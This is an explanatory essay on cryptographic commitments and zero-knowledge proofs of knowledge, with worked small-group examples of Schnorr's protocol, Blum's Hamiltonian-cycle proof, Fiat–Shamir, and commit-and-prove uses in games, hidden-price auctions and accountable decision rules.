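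If the seller asks for 11 thousand, the buyer has to walk away, because every limit from 0 to 10 thousand leads to that result. The seller could have worked this out from the rule and the range of possible limits before the buyer published anything. The same holds for any perfectly hiding commitment. The statement "this commitment can be opened to m" is true of every m, so the commitment rules out no values. It can entail an action only if every possible value leads to that action, and then the rule and the public input entail it without the commitment.

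In Bulls-and-Cows, a perfectly hiding commitment never lets the player deduce the next score while all 27,216 numbers are still possible. Any guess would score +5 if it were the secret number and something else if it weren't. Earlier scores narrow the possibilities as the game goes on, assuming the host has followed the rule, but the commitment doesn't narrow them any further.

The commitment doesn't shift the odds either. By Bayes' rule, the seller's probability for a limit m after seeing c should be

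P(m | c) = P(m) × P(c | m) / P(c).

For the small Pedersen scheme, P(c | m) is 1/11 for every m, so P(c) is also 1/11 and the two cancel. If the seller thought there was a 60% chance that the buyer would walk away at 6 thousand, he should still think so after seeing the number 16. He might learn something from her decision to commit at all, since a buyer who expects to give way may be less willing to do so. But he would learn the same thing whichever of the 11 numbers she published.

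The scheme is perfectly hiding, so the buyer's commitment, 16, is mathematically as much a commitment to 7 as to 5, and it is misleading to say that it "contains" 5. In practice she would use a much larger group, where she is bound to 5 because she knows the r that goes with it and can't compute the r for any other value. With numbers as small as these, she could easily compute the others. The seller's belief that she is bound therefore depends on assumptions about her computing power and about who chose h. If she secretly knew the logarithm, she could open the commitment to any limit, and the number she published would look no different.

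With perfect binding, the commitment determines the value. Suppose the buyer uses the RSA scheme to commit to a single bit, where 1 means she will buy at 6 thousand and 0 means she will walk away. She publishes 10. Only 396 produces 10, and 396 is even, so the bit is 0 and she will walk away. The commitment, the public key, the rule and the price entail her action, but in practice the modulus is hundreds of digits long, and the seller can't work out the answer from them.

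The verifier also can't predict the action directly from the commitment without learning the value. Suppose he had an efficient program that took a commitment and a price and worked out whether the buyer would buy under the rule. He could use it to win the hiding game by naming two values that lead to different actions, running the program on the commitment he received, and seeing which value the result matched. Even a program that was right only 51% of the time would give him a lasting edge over a coin toss, which the definition of computational hiding also rules out. So if a scheme is hiding in either sense, a verifier with realistic resources can't use an unopened commitment to predict an action that depends on the value, unless the committer proves something further about that value.

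A commitment also doesn't force the committer to follow her rule. A buyer who has committed to a limit of 5 can still pay 6. If she opens the commitment, the seller will see that she broke the rule. That prospect may deter her if she has something to lose by it, but she can avoid it by not opening the commitment.

### What an unopened commitment leaves open

Hiding also keeps the verifier from telling whether there is a meaningful value behind the commitment at all. A host could publish 64 random hexadecimal characters and call them the salted hash of its number. A player couldn't distinguish them from a real hash, even though the chance that any of the 27,216 numbers with any 128-bit salt would produce them is about 1 in 10^34. In Pedersen's scheme, a random member of the group has an opening to every value, but someone who just picked it from the group would not know any of them. The verifier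 therefore can't infer from the commitment that the sender knows an opening.

Even a properly made commitment can contain something useless. The host might have committed to a word, or to 00000, which breaks the rules of the game. A forecaster might have committed to a sentence vague enough to fit any outcome. Unless the buyer stated the unit when she committed, her 5 could mean five hundred dollars or five thousand. The verifier discovers these problems only at the opening, and by then he may already have acted on the commitment.

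He also can't tell whether it is the only commitment. A forecaster who wants to look as if he predicted the winners of ten two-way elections can commit to each of the 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations, place the commitments where nobody will see them together, and open the right one afterwards. This doesn't break binding, which only rules out opening a single commitment to two different values. A host could cover all 27,216 numbers in the same way with less than a megabyte of hashes.

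Asking for a single string doesn't necessarily solve this. In a hash tree, a committer repeatedly hashes pairs of hashes until one is left. The forecaster could put all 1,024 forecasts in such a tree, publish the final hash, and later reveal one forecast along with the ten other hashes that connect it to the published one. To rule this out, the verifier has to insist in advance on a single commitment whose entire contents the forecaster will reveal. He also needs to know when the forecaster published it. A hash doesn't show its date, so that evidence has to come from a source the forecaster can't alter, such as a newspaper or another person's records.

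The person who publishes a commitment may not have created it. If one bidder in an auction publishes a salted hash of her bid, a rival can publish the same hash, wait for her to reveal the bid and the salt, and then reveal them as his own. Including the bidder's name in the hashed text prevents this, because his copy would open to her name. Rejecting identical commitments would also stop him, but that isn't enough for Pedersen's scheme, where he can change the committed bid without knowing what it is. Suppose she bids 5 with r = 4 and publishes 16. He multiplies 16 by g, which is 2, and publishes the result, 9 modulo 23. Multiplying by g adds one to its exponent, so 9 is a commitment to a bid of 6 with the same r. When she opens hers with 5 and 4, he opens his with 6 and 4 and outbids her by a thousand dollars.

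He did not know his own bid until she revealed hers, and he broke neither the hiding of her commitment nor the binding of his. Dolev, Dwork and Naor, in *Non-Malleable Cryptography*, define a stronger property, non-malleability, to exclude such attacks. For encryption, it requires that nobody who sees one encrypted message can produce a different one whose contents are related to the first. They extend the idea to commitments and present schemes that achieve it without a trusted centre. Pedersen's scheme lacks this property because multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values, which also makes the scheme convenient for other purposes.

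Neither hiding nor binding requires anyone to open a commitment. In the coin toss for the car, Alice learns who won as soon as Bob announces his bit, before she opens her commitment. If she has lost, she can say that her computer crashed and ask for another toss. If Bob accepts this excuse once, her chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and if he accepts it every time, she is certain to win eventually. A forecaster gains a similar advantage by committing to one prediction about each of a hundred events and opening only the correct ones.

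Bob can protect himself by agreeing with Alice beforehand that she loses if she refuses to open, or by having her leave a deposit. Cryptographers have also designed timed commitments, which Bob can force open by doing a long computation that extra computers don't speed up. He eventually gets the value, but the commitment hides it for only a limited time.

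## How can knowledge of a secret be proved without revealing it?

A host that publishes 64 random characters in place of a real commitment can't open them, but the player finds this out only when the game ends. To reassure her earlier, the host would have to prove that it knows an opening without revealing it. Cryptographers call such a proof a zero-knowledge proof of knowledge.

An early use of zero-knowledge proofs was proving identity. Feige, Fiat and Shamir point out in *Zero Knowledge Proofs of Identity* (1987) that ID cards, credit cards, passwords and PINs all reveal the same secret every time, so a dishonest verifier can copy it and pose as its owner. They wanted the owner to be able to prove she knows the secret without helping anyone impersonate her later.

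### A secret that certainly exists

The small group from the Pedersen example, made up of the 11 remainders of powers of g = 2 modulo 23, is enough to show how such a proof works. The prover picks a secret exponent, s = 7, and publishes y = 13, the remainder of 2^7. The secret is the discrete logarithm of 13, which is easy to compute in this small group but not in one of realistic size.

Suppose the prover claims only that 13 has a discrete logarithm. Every member of the group has one, so the claim is true whoever makes it. The verifier can check group membership himself by confirming that 13^11 leaves a remainder of 1. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Knowledge*, Lindell points out that a zero-knowledge proof of this claim would be trivial, because the prover could just send the word "yes". He compares the logarithm to the shortest route between two places, which certainly exists, though a given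 traveller may not know it.

The verifier therefore needs to learn something about the prover. Feige and colleagues note that the verifier should accept one prover and reject another with the same public value, depending on what each knows. The same problem affects perfectly hiding commitments, because an opening to every value exists.

A proof of knowledge can also reveal less about the world than a proof of existence. In 1987, when Fermat's last theorem was still open, Feige and colleagues gave the informal example of a mathematician who convinces a sceptic that he has settled it, without revealing whether he has a proof or a counterexample.

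### Schnorr's protocol

Claus Schnorr published the standard method for discrete logarithms in 1989. One run in the small group goes as follows.

1. The prover picks a fresh random number k from 0 to 10 and sends t = g^k mod 23. She picks 3 and sends 8.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge c from 0 to 10 and sends it. He picks 4.
3. The prover replies with z = k + cs, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. She computes 3 + 4 × 7 = 31 and sends 9.
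4. The verifier checks that g^z = t × y^c mod 23. On the left, 2^9 = 512 leaves 6. On the right, 13^4 leaves 18, and 8 × 18 = 144 also leaves 6, so he accepts.

A prover who knows s and follows the steps always passes, because g^(k + cs) is g^k multiplied by (g^s)^c. The random k keeps her reply from exposing s. Given only the challenge 4 and the reply 9, every secret from 0 to 10 remains possible, each with its own k. The number t = 8 determines that k = 3, but recovering k from t requires computing a discrete logarithm.

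To see why the check is evidence that she knows s, suppose someone could take the prover back to the moment after she sent 8 and give her the challenge 6 instead. She would compute 3 + 6 × 7 = 45 and reply 1. The two replies satisfy 9 = k + 4s and 1 = k + 6s, and subtracting one equation from the other removes k:

s = (9 − 1) / (4 − 6) = −4 = 7 mod 11.

An algorithm that recovers the secret in this way is called an extractor. It doesn't need access to the prover's internal workings, only the ability to rewind her and send another challenge. Anyone who can answer two different challenges after sending the same t can therefore produce the secret. A prover who can't produce it can answer at most one of the 11 possible challenges, so she passes at most one time in 11. With 128-bit challenges, that limit falls to 1 in 2^128.

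The prover must never reuse k. If she sends t = 8 in two sessions and receives the challenges 4 and 6, anyone who recorded both sessions can do the same subtraction.

### Why the verifier can't do the same

An extractor gets the secret by questioning the prover, and in some tests the verifier can do the same. Suppose the secret is the factorisation of 1591, and the verifier asks for square roots modulo 1591, which are easy to compute for someone who knows the factors. Feige and colleagues discuss a test of this kind. The verifier squares 100, divides by 1591 to get the remainder 454, and asks for a square root of 454. The possible answers below 1591 are 100, 788, 803 and 1491. The prover can't tell which one he started from, so half the time she returns 788 or 803. If she returns 788, he subtracts 100 and gets 688, which shares the factor 43 with 1591. He is then convinced that she knows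 the factors, but he has also learned them himself.

In Schnorr's protocol, the verifier gets only one reply for each t, but the extractor needs two replies for the same t. Bellare and Goldreich point out that, in general, if a proof of knowledge is also zero-knowledge, the extractor can't recover the secret from a single accepted conversation.

The verifier might still learn something less than the whole secret. Listing everything he might learn would be hopeless, so cryptographers avoid it. The textbook chapter *Proofs and algorithms* quotes Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of zero-knowledge proofs: "Let's not try to define knowledge, but try to define zero-knowledge." The definition uses a simulator, an algorithm that produces conversations like the real ones without having the secret.

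For Schnorr's protocol, the simulator first picks the challenge and the reply, say c = 5 and z = 6, and then computes the t that makes the check succeed. Here 2^6 leaves 18 and 13^5 leaves 4. Dividing 18 by 4 in this arithmetic gives 16, because 4 × 16 = 64 leaves 18. The transcript is therefore t = 16, c = 5, z = 6. A real prover who picked k = 4 would have sent 16 and answered the challenge 5 with 4 + 35 = 39, which leaves 6, producing the same transcript.

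There are 121 transcripts that pass the check, one for each pair of challenge and reply. The simulator produces each with probability 1/121, as do a real prover and verifier who pick their numbers at random. No test, however powerful, can distinguish the two sources, so the verifier can learn nothing from a real transcript that he couldn't learn from one he made himself.

A bluffer can use the simulator to pass only by luck, because she has to send t before she hears the challenge. If she sends 16, she can answer only the challenge 5.

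### The definition

Bellare and Goldreich built a general definition from the extractor. Let p(x) be the probability that a given prover convinces the verifier when the public statement is x. The verifier's program is a test of knowledge for a relation R, with knowledge error κ(x), if it meets two conditions:

- Non-triviality: some prover convinces the verifier every time, for every x that has a witness.
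- Validity: there are a single extractor and a constant d that work for every prover and every x that has a witness. Whenever p(x) > κ(x), the extractor, given x and the ability to run the prover, finds a witness in an expected number of steps of at most |x|^d / (p(x) − κ(x)), where |x| is the length of x.

The knowledge error is roughly the chance that a prover could pass without knowing a witness. It is 1/11 in the small version of Schnorr's protocol. If a test has a knowledge error of 1/2 and a prover passes 75% of the time, the bound on the extractor's running time is 4 × |x|^d steps. The bound grows to 100 × |x|^d steps for a prover who passes 51% of the time, and there is no bound for one who passes 50% of the time.

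The extractor has to be the same for all provers. If it could be different for each one, every prover would meet the condition, because for any secret there is a program that has the secret written into it and prints it. Lindell raises this problem with a first attempt at a definition, in which a machine knows a witness if some related machine can print it. Bellare and Goldreich also keep the prover's private notes from the extractor, because the aim is to define the knowledge that her answers demonstrate.

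The earlier definitions, by Feige and colleagues and by Tompa and Woll, required an extractor only for provers whose success rate stays above some fixed power of 1/n, where n is the length of the statement. Bellare and Goldreich describe a prover who succeeds with probability 1/n on some statements, 1/n² on others, 1/n³ on others, and so on without end. Wherever the cut-off is, her success rate falls below it on infinitely many statements, and the old definitions don't require an extractor for those. Cryptographers had assumed that rates below the cut-off were negligible and so didn't matter, but her success isn't negligible, because it is as high as 1/n on infinitely many statements.

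This gap matters in the earlier case of Alice, who sends Bob a solution only if he seems to have it already. To prove that she tells him nothing new, we have to show that Bob could have extracted the solution from his own side of the conversation. We couldn't show this under the old definitions if Bob succeeded at these uneven rates, but we can under the new one if the knowledge error is zero, because the extractor's running time rises smoothly as Bob's success rate falls.

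The new definition also doesn't cover statements that have no witness, so a program could meet it and still accept some false statements. Bellare and Goldreich defend this omission with the example of a computer that stores a public value for each user. Each user computed her value from a secret when she registered, so nobody doubts that a witness exists. When a witness might not exist, the verifier needs a separate guarantee, called soundness, that attempts to prove false statements almost always fail.

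### Proving any checkable secret

Schnorr's protocol works for discrete logarithms. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1987) describes a protocol that extends to any relation a computer can check quickly. The secret is a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but nobody knows an efficient method for finding such a route in every large network that has one.

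Take five points with links 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 2–4, 3–5 and 4–5. The prover knows the cycle 1–2–4–5–3–1. In each round, she shuffles the points into boxes labelled A to E. Suppose point 2 goes into A, point 5 into B, point 1 into C, point 4 into D and point 3 into E. For each pair of boxes she prepares another box, which holds 1 if the two points have a link and 0 if they don't:

| AB | AC | AD | AE | BC | BD | BE | CD | CE | DE |
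|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

She locks all 15 boxes, which on a computer means committing to their contents. The verifier then tosses a coin to choose between two requests.

- If he asks for the network, she opens every box. He checks that the contents are a shuffled copy of the right network, but he sees nothing of the cycle.
- If he asks for the cycle, she opens only AC, CE, BE, BD and AD. He sees five 1s that form a loop through all five boxes, but he doesn't know which point is in which box.

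A prover who doesn't know a cycle can lock up the real network, but then she fails if the verifier asks to see a cycle. If she locks up a different network that has a cycle she knows, she fails if he asks to see everything. She therefore passes each round with probability at most 1/2. After n rounds with fresh shuffles, her chance of passing them all is at most 2^−n, or about one in a million after 20 rounds.

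After the prover locks the boxes, the extractor makes one request, rewinds her to that point, and makes the other. Her two answers, the loop and the list of points, together give the cycle in the original network. Over 20 rounds, the verifier can make 2^20 different series of requests. A prover who can answer only one request in every round survives exactly one of those series. If she survives more than one, she can answer both requests in at least one round. The extractor finds such a round by trying both requests in each round and continuing with the one she answers. This takes at most 40 requests.

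The simulator guesses the verifier's request in advance and locks up either the real network or a random loop to match. If the guess is wrong, it rewinds the verifier and starts the round again. On average it needs two attempts per round. Blum warns that this fails if the prover sends all the rounds at once, because the simulator would then have to guess every request correctly in the same attempt. For 20 rounds that would take about a million attempts.

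To use the protocol for another secret, the prover translates the public test into a network so that any witness becomes a cycle and any cycle can be turned back into a witness. Computer scientists know how to do this for every relation with short, quickly checkable witnesses. Blum applies the protocol to mathematics, so that someone with a formal proof of a theorem can convince a sceptic that she has one without revealing anything about it except an upper limit on its length. The host in Bulls-and-Cows could likewise prove that it knows a legal number and a salt that together hash to its published string. The network would be very large, because computing SHA-256 takes tens of thousands of logical operations, so practical systems use more direct methods.

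Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson had already proved a similar general result by colouring networks with three colours. According to Blum, their method needs about kE requests for a network with E links to reduce the chance of successful cheating below 2^−k, while his needs only k. Such results rely on commitments. According to Block's *CS 594* (2026), Blum's protocol assumes a commitment scheme with computational hiding and almost perfect binding. A verifier who kept the locked boxes and later broke the hiding would find the cycle.

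### Is being able to extract a secret the same as knowing it?

In practice, nobody rewinds the prover. The extractor is used only in an argument about what the prover could do, and one may doubt whether that ability amounts to knowledge. Lindell compares the prover to a student, who knows the material if she can produce it, though examiners test only a sample. *A Precise Computational Approach to Knowledge* (Pass, 2006) describes the cryptographic tradition as holding that people know only what they can feasibly compute.

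On that view, it doesn't matter that the rewinding is imaginary, because a prover who could have answered either 4 or 6 after sending 8 can write down both answers and do the subtraction herself. This assumes that she can put both questions to whatever produces her answers, which may not be true if a locked device holds the secret or several parties share it.

The definition counts some odd cases as knowledge. Feige and colleagues concede that a prover may not be "aware" of what it knows. The secret might be in a part of a program that the program never reads out, or it might emerge only from a complicated calculation on many of the prover's answers. Ordinary usage is similar. We would usually say that someone knows a phone number if she can dial it by feel but can't recite it, and an observer could get the number by watching which keys she presses.

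A more serious difficulty is that the extractor may be able to find the secret without the prover. In the group with 11 members, it can find the exponent 7 by trying every power of 2. Any prover then counts as knowing the secret, even one that always sends 0. Extracting a witness is evidence about the prover only when the witness is hard to find without her help.

Cryptographers disagree about whether a definition of proving knowledge should cover provers with unlimited computing power. Feige and colleagues exclude them because such a prover, by definition, knows everything about the public statement. Bellare and Goldreich include them. Their extractor, an algorithm that questions the prover, has only modest computing power and relies on the prover for the rest, so they can still ask which facts it could obtain.

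The definition of a proof of knowledge also treats knowledge as a matter of how much work it takes to extract the secret, rather than as a yes-or-no question. Suppose the knowledge error is zero and a prover passes only once in a trillion attempts. The definition guarantees that an extractor can recover the secret, but it may have to run her about a trillion times. It would be a stretch to say that she simply knows the secret, so it seems better to state how much work the extraction would take.

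The definition concerns how often a prover succeeds, but the verifier usually sees only one run, in which a bluffer could be lucky. Suppose the verifier starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that the prover knows a Hamiltonian cycle, and she then passes 20 rounds. A prover who knows the cycle always passes, and one who doesn't passes all 20 rounds with a probability of at most 1 in 2^20. The odds that she knows it therefore rise from 1 to 99 to at least 10,000 to 1. This is strong evidence, but Feige and colleagues are right to call the justification "purely statistical".

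### How epistemic logicians describe it

Logicians who study knowledge have tried to fit these proofs into their own theory, but they face the problem of logical omniscience, because the standard account assumes that agents know everything that follows from what they know. The public value 13 determines the exponent 7, so on this account both the prover and the verifier would automatically know the secret. Fischer and Zuck (1987) make this objection in *Relative Knowledge and Belief*, using square roots modulo a large number.

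Their remedy resembles algorithmic knowledge, except that the efficient algorithm outputs either a correct value or "?". In the small group, the algorithm could read the number on the prover's private tape, raise 2 to that power and compare the remainder with the public value. If the public value is 13, it outputs 7 when the tape holds 7, and "?" when the tape holds any other number from 0 to 10. It can't compute discrete logarithms in general. Fischer and Zuck call this kind of knowledge accidental, because the prover just happens to have the right number, and they suggest that it may be the essence of what she proves.

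Earlier researchers could express what the prover knows and what the verifier comes to believe about her, but not that the verifier learns nothing else. Halpern, Moses and Tuttle (1988), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge*, went further by introducing practical knowledge, which accounts for an agent's limited computing power. They used it to define interactive proofs and showed that the verifier in a zero-knowledge proof gains no practical knowledge of any fact except the one being proved. They did not find a formula that holds exactly when a proof is zero-knowledge.

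Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009), in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge*, supplied one. Wang (2020), in *Zero-Knowledge and An Epistemic Characterization of it*, sets it out in terms of what the verifier can generate. Write G(M, m, λ) for the statement that the verifier, using method M on what he has seen by time m, can produce a value that satisfies a relation R with probability at least λ. Let s be the prover's secret and x the public statement. The formula is then

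(s is a witness for x) and G(M, m, λ) ⇒ G(M′, 0, λ − ε).

This condition must hold at the start of every conversation, for every R that a computer can test quickly, every m and every λ. For each efficient M, there must be an efficient M′ that satisfies it with a negligible ε. This means the verifier could already produce, before talking to the prover, anything he can produce afterward, with almost the same chance of success.

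For example, let R hold for a value if it is the last binary digit of the prover's secret. If the proof is zero-knowledge and the verifier can name that digit 90% of the time after a conversation, he could already name it almost 90% of the time before. To do so, he runs the simulator at time 0 to get a conversation and applies M to the result. For the converse, Halpern, Pass and Raman show that if the formula holds for every relation, then one can choose a relation for which M′ provides a simulator.

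The formula defines "learning" as a change in what someone can do, and it also treats the prover's knowledge as an ability. According to the 2009 paper, variants of the formula characterise proofs of knowledge, which concern whether the prover can generate a witness.

Other logicians study what justifies the verifier's belief that the prover knows the secret. In *A logic of interactive proofs* (Lehnherr, Ognjanović and Studer, 2021), the justification is a run of the protocol itself. If the prover has the evidence, a run of complexity n justifies this belief with a probability above 1 − 1/n^k for any k, once n is large enough. If she lacks it, the probability is below 1/n^k. *Intuitionistic Epistemic Logic* (2014) uses zero-knowledge proofs, alongside testimony from an authority, as an example of knowing that a statement is true without possessing a proof of it. The verifier is like someone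 who has heard from a reliable witness, except that he has no proof to show anyone else.

### Why nobody else need be convinced

Suppose the verifier shows a friend the transcript t = 16, c = 5, z = 6. The friend can check the equation but can't tell whether the prover took part, since the verifier could have made the transcript himself by choosing c and z first and then computing t. The verifier is convinced because he knows he picked the challenge at random after receiving t, but the transcript doesn't show that order. A film of the exchange wouldn't convince the friend either, because the verifier and the prover could have agreed on the challenge beforehand.

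Pass describes a prover who wants to convince a gatekeeper of her identity without leaving evidence that a third party would believe. He finds that the usual definition may not guarantee this, because it requires only that the simulator be efficient in a loose sense. For example, a gatekeeper might perform n steps of computation in 99% of conversations and n^50 in the rest. The obvious simulator might then take around n^50 steps to produce even one of the short conversations. With n = 10, the gatekeeper would hold a record that took him 10 steps to obtain but would have taken him 10^50 steps to fake, so a third party might well believe it. Pass therefore proposes a stricter requirement, under which the verifier could have reconstructed any conversation in, say, twice the time he spent on it.

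In Schnorr's protocol, a verifier can obtain evidence that he can show to others if he departs from the rules and uses a hash of t as his challenge instead of a random number. The simulator can then no longer choose the challenge first, because the t it computes will almost always hash to something else. With 11 possible challenges, it would succeed after about 11 attempts, but with 128-bit challenges it would need about 2^128. A transcript with challenges that long is hard to fake, so it gives a third party reason to believe that someone who knew the secret took part.

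Cryptographers therefore call Schnorr's protocol honest-verifier zero-knowledge. The simulation covers a verifier who picks his challenge at random, as instructed. This argument doesn't establish whether a verifier who chooses it differently can learn the secret.

One remedy is to use challenges of 0 or 1 and repeat the protocol many times, so that the simulator can guess each challenge in about two attempts. Another is to have the verifier commit to his challenge before he sees t. *Some Facets of Complexity Theory and Cryptography* reports that honest-verifier protocols can always be converted if the verifier sends only public random bits. For certain three-message proofs like Schnorr's, Cramer, Damgård and MacKenzie give an efficient conversion that keeps the number of messages constant.

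### Proofs without a conversation

A prover who wants to convince everybody can use the dishonest verifier's trick herself. She hashes t, takes the result as the challenge and publishes the reply. This is called the Fiat–Shamir method. Nobody has to send her a challenge, and anyone can check the proof at any time.

A toy rule can replace the hash by setting the challenge to the remainder when t is divided by 11. If the prover picks k = 3, then t = 8 and the challenge is 8. She computes 3 + 8 × 7 = 59 and replies with its remainder after division by 11, which is 4. A reader can check the reply by comparing 2^4 = 16 with 8 × 13^8. Since 13^8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23, the second value is also 16.

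Under this rule, the simulated transcript t = 16, c = 5, z = 6 happens to count as a valid proof, because 16 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. One simulated transcript in 11 will pass by accident, and a forger can keep making them until one does. The challenge therefore has to be long enough to defeat all the attempts she could make in private. In a live conversation, a 40-bit challenge gives her about one chance in a trillion, and the verifier can refuse to talk to her after the first failure. If she works alone with a hash function, she can try a million transcripts a second and expect to beat a 40-bit challenge in about 13 days.

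The prover must also hash the public value y together with t. Otherwise, a cheater can choose y last. For example, she can take t = 8, which gives the challenge 8, pick the reply 1, and solve 2 = 8 × y^8 to get y = 3. In a large group, if she picked t without knowing its discrete logarithm, she would have a valid proof for a public value whose secret she doesn't know.

In this version, the prover computes the challenge herself, so the extractor can't send her a new one. The security proof instead uses the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as random. The extractor rewinds the prover to the point where she looked up the hash, gives her a different answer and gets the second reply it needs. Nobody could change a real hash function's output this way, so the earlier caution about the model applies here too.

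If the prover adds a message to the text she hashes, the proof becomes a digital signature on that message. A verifier can pass it on to people who never spoke to her, and they will have the same evidence he has. She can no longer deny that someone with the secret made the proof.

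## Can the verifier be shown that the secret settles a particular action?

A prover can show which action her secret entails by proving something about the value she committed to. She first publishes a commitment c to her secret s, made with randomness r. When a public input x comes up, she announces an action y and gives a zero-knowledge proof that she knows a pair (s, r) for which

Commit(s, r) = c and f(s, x) = y,

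where f is the stated rule. The first equation ties the proof to the secret she committed to, and the second ties that secret to the action. *A Practical Post-Quantum Distributed Ledger Protocol for Financial Institutions* (2026) calls this arrangement a commit-and-prove system.

The agent has to give a proof of knowledge, showing that it knows an opening of the commitment to a value that entails the action. Proving only that such an opening exists is not enough, because a perfectly hiding commitment has an opening to every possible value, so a suitable one exists for any action that some value entails.

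### A score with a proof attached

In Bulls-and-Cows, suppose the host picks 12345, adds a 128-bit salt and publishes a hash of both. The player guesses 12385, and the host answers +4 with a proof that it knows a number and salt that a public program would accept. The program takes the number and salt as private inputs, and the hash, guess and score as public ones. It recomputes the hash and score and accepts only if both match. If the host answers +3 instead, it knows no number and salt that the program would accept, so it can't feasibly make a proof that passes.

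The proof for the next guess has to be about the same number. If the host could prove one score with one number and the next score with another, an extractor could recover both numbers and their salts, which would be two openings of the same commitment. Binding rules this out for a host with realistic computing power. After any number of rounds, the player can conclude that every score she has heard follows from a single number chosen before her first guess.

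With the commitment alone, she couldn't conclude this until the host opened it. Now a host that miscounts or dishonestly changes its number fails immediately, because it can't prove the score.

A prover can also show what her rule requires in a situation before that situation arises. For example, the buyer who published the commitment 16 announced that she would pay any price up to her limit. Before the seller names a price, she can prove that her limit is below 6 thousand dollars. He then knows that her rule requires her to refuse a price of 6 thousand, which he couldn't have worked out from the commitment.

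Programmers have built several games with such proofs. Ecosyste.ms' *A Mastermind game with zk-SNARKs* describes one whose program checks exactly the two equations above. Making a proof took about 18 seconds and checking it took about one, with software that is now several years old. zkVerify hosts a playable version of the same idea. *ZK Battleship* (Mathew, Sangtani and colleagues, 2026) uses such proofs in the game where each player hides ships on a grid of a hundred squares and must say whether each shot hits. With its faster design, a proof about the starting board took under 0.3 seconds on average, even when ships filled every square.

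That starting proof shows that the board is legal, with every ship straight, unbroken and inside the grid, and no two overlapping. A Bulls-and-Cows host must give a similar proof. Otherwise it could commit to 00000 and prove a correct score for every guess. The player would never win, because the rules don't allow her to guess 00000.

In a short game, a host could skip the proofs and open its commitment at the end, as Kocakir and Ugurdag propose for chatbots. *Using zero-knowledge for a secret state*, a programming tutorial based on Minesweeper, acknowledges that this would be enough for that game too. Proofs are more useful when a game has no natural end, when the player must act on an answer before the host opens the commitment, or when the secret has to stay secret afterwards. In the Battleship game, players never have to reveal the ships that their opponent missed, so they can reuse a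 successful layout.

### A hidden price, worked by hand

Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026), in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, apply the method to selling. They retell a story about Goethe, who wanted to find out how much a publisher would pay for a poem. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and invited the publisher to make an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that. Canetti and colleagues replace the lawyer with proofs.

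In their simplest example, a seller commits to a price s, and the buyer then states the most she would pay, v. If s is at most v, the seller opens the commitment and she buys at s. Otherwise he proves that s is greater than v, and she should learn nothing more.

Suppose the price is 6 thousand dollars, out of a possible 0 to 7 thousand. In binary, 6 is 110. The seller commits to each digit separately, using the earlier small group of remainders after division by 23. For a 0 he raises 2 to a random power, and for a 1 he raises 3 to a random power. If his powers are 2, 4 and 3, he publishes 3² = 9, 3⁴ = 12 and 2³ = 8. Every number in the group is a power of both 2 and 3, so the buyer can't tell which base he used. In a large group with randomly chosen bases, the seller knows an exponent for each published number in only one base, so if he knows one in the base used for 1s, the digit is a 1.

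The buyer says 4, so the seller has to prove that his price is at least 5, which is 101 in binary. A three-digit binary number is at least 101 if its first digit is 1 and at least one of the other two is also 1. The seller therefore proves that he knows a power of 3 that gives 9, using Schnorr's protocol. He then proves that he knows a power of 3 that gives 12 or one that gives 8, without revealing which. For this he combines a real Schnorr proof with a simulated one:

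1. In a large group he wouldn't know the exponent for 8, so he simulates that half. He picks the challenge 2 and the reply 5, and calculates that the first message has to be 2, because 3⁵ and 2 × 8² both leave a remainder of 13.
2. For 12, he picks a random k = 6 and computes 3⁶, which leaves 16. He sends the buyer 16 and 2.
3. The buyer sends a random challenge, 9.
4. The seller has to split 9 into two challenges. He has already used 2 for the simulated half, so the real half gets 7. His reply to it is 6 + 7 × 4 = 34, which leaves 1 after division by 11. He sends the challenges 7 and 2 with the replies 1 and 5.
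5. The buyer checks that 7 + 2 = 9 and that both halves pass Schnorr's test. For the real half, 12⁷ leaves 16, and 16 × 16 = 256 leaves 3, which equals 3¹.

A seller who knew neither exponent would have to simulate both halves, which means fixing both challenges in advance. They would then have only a 1 in 11 chance of adding up to the buyer's challenge. The buyer can't tell which half an honest seller simulated, because real and simulated transcripts look the same. She learns that the price is 5, 6 or 7 thousand, as she would have if an honest lawyer had told her only that her offer was too low.

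Sometimes a buyer needs to know something about the seller's rule before she states her value. In another example, the seller charges one hidden price, s₁, for a 50% chance of getting the item and a second, s₂, for the other 50%. If half the buyer's stated value is below s₁, she gets nothing. If it is at least s₁ but below s₂, she pays s₁ for the 50% chance. Otherwise, she gets the item for s₁ + s₂. Suppose s₁ = 4 and s₂ = 1. A buyer who values the item at 6 and says so gets nothing, because half of 6 is less than 4. If she claims 8, she gets the item for 5. Canetti and colleagues show that stating her true value is always best for the buyer exactly when s₁ ≤ s₂. The seller can prove that his two committed prices satisfy this inequality before the buyer states her value.

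They prove a general theorem in which the secret is the seller's whole rule. The public function f is then an interpreter that runs the hidden rule on the buyers' reports. The buyers learn that the rule has certain properties and that it produced the announced outcome. If two rules share the proved properties and give the same outcome, a buyer with realistic computing power can't have a noticeably better than 1/2 chance of guessing which one the seller used.

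The theorem covers only properties that someone can state formally. A regulator who wants to check that a seller respects the spirit of a law may still have to read the hidden rule. The method also does not help a buyer choose between two hidden offers, since both may have the same proved properties.

### What has to hold besides the proof

The verifier has to know which rule the proof is about. In the Minesweeper tutorial, the program that checks the proofs contains a list of long constants from which nobody can read the rule. *Using zero-knowledge for a secret state* therefore advises users to compile the published source code themselves and compare the result. The published rule may also contain an error, and a proof would then show that the prover had followed the wrong rule. The Mastermind game comes with a warning that its code was written by a beginner and may contain mistakes. If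 an agent acts through a neural network, f has to cover the network's whole computation, so the proofs require far more computing power.

Some proposals keep the rule secret. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes logs showing that an automated system made all its decisions under the same policy. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes audits of secret government records against rules that are also secret. Such proofs can show that an official didn't change the rule from case to case. But a secret rule that permitted everything would pass the same test, so the public would also need a proof about what the rule forbids.

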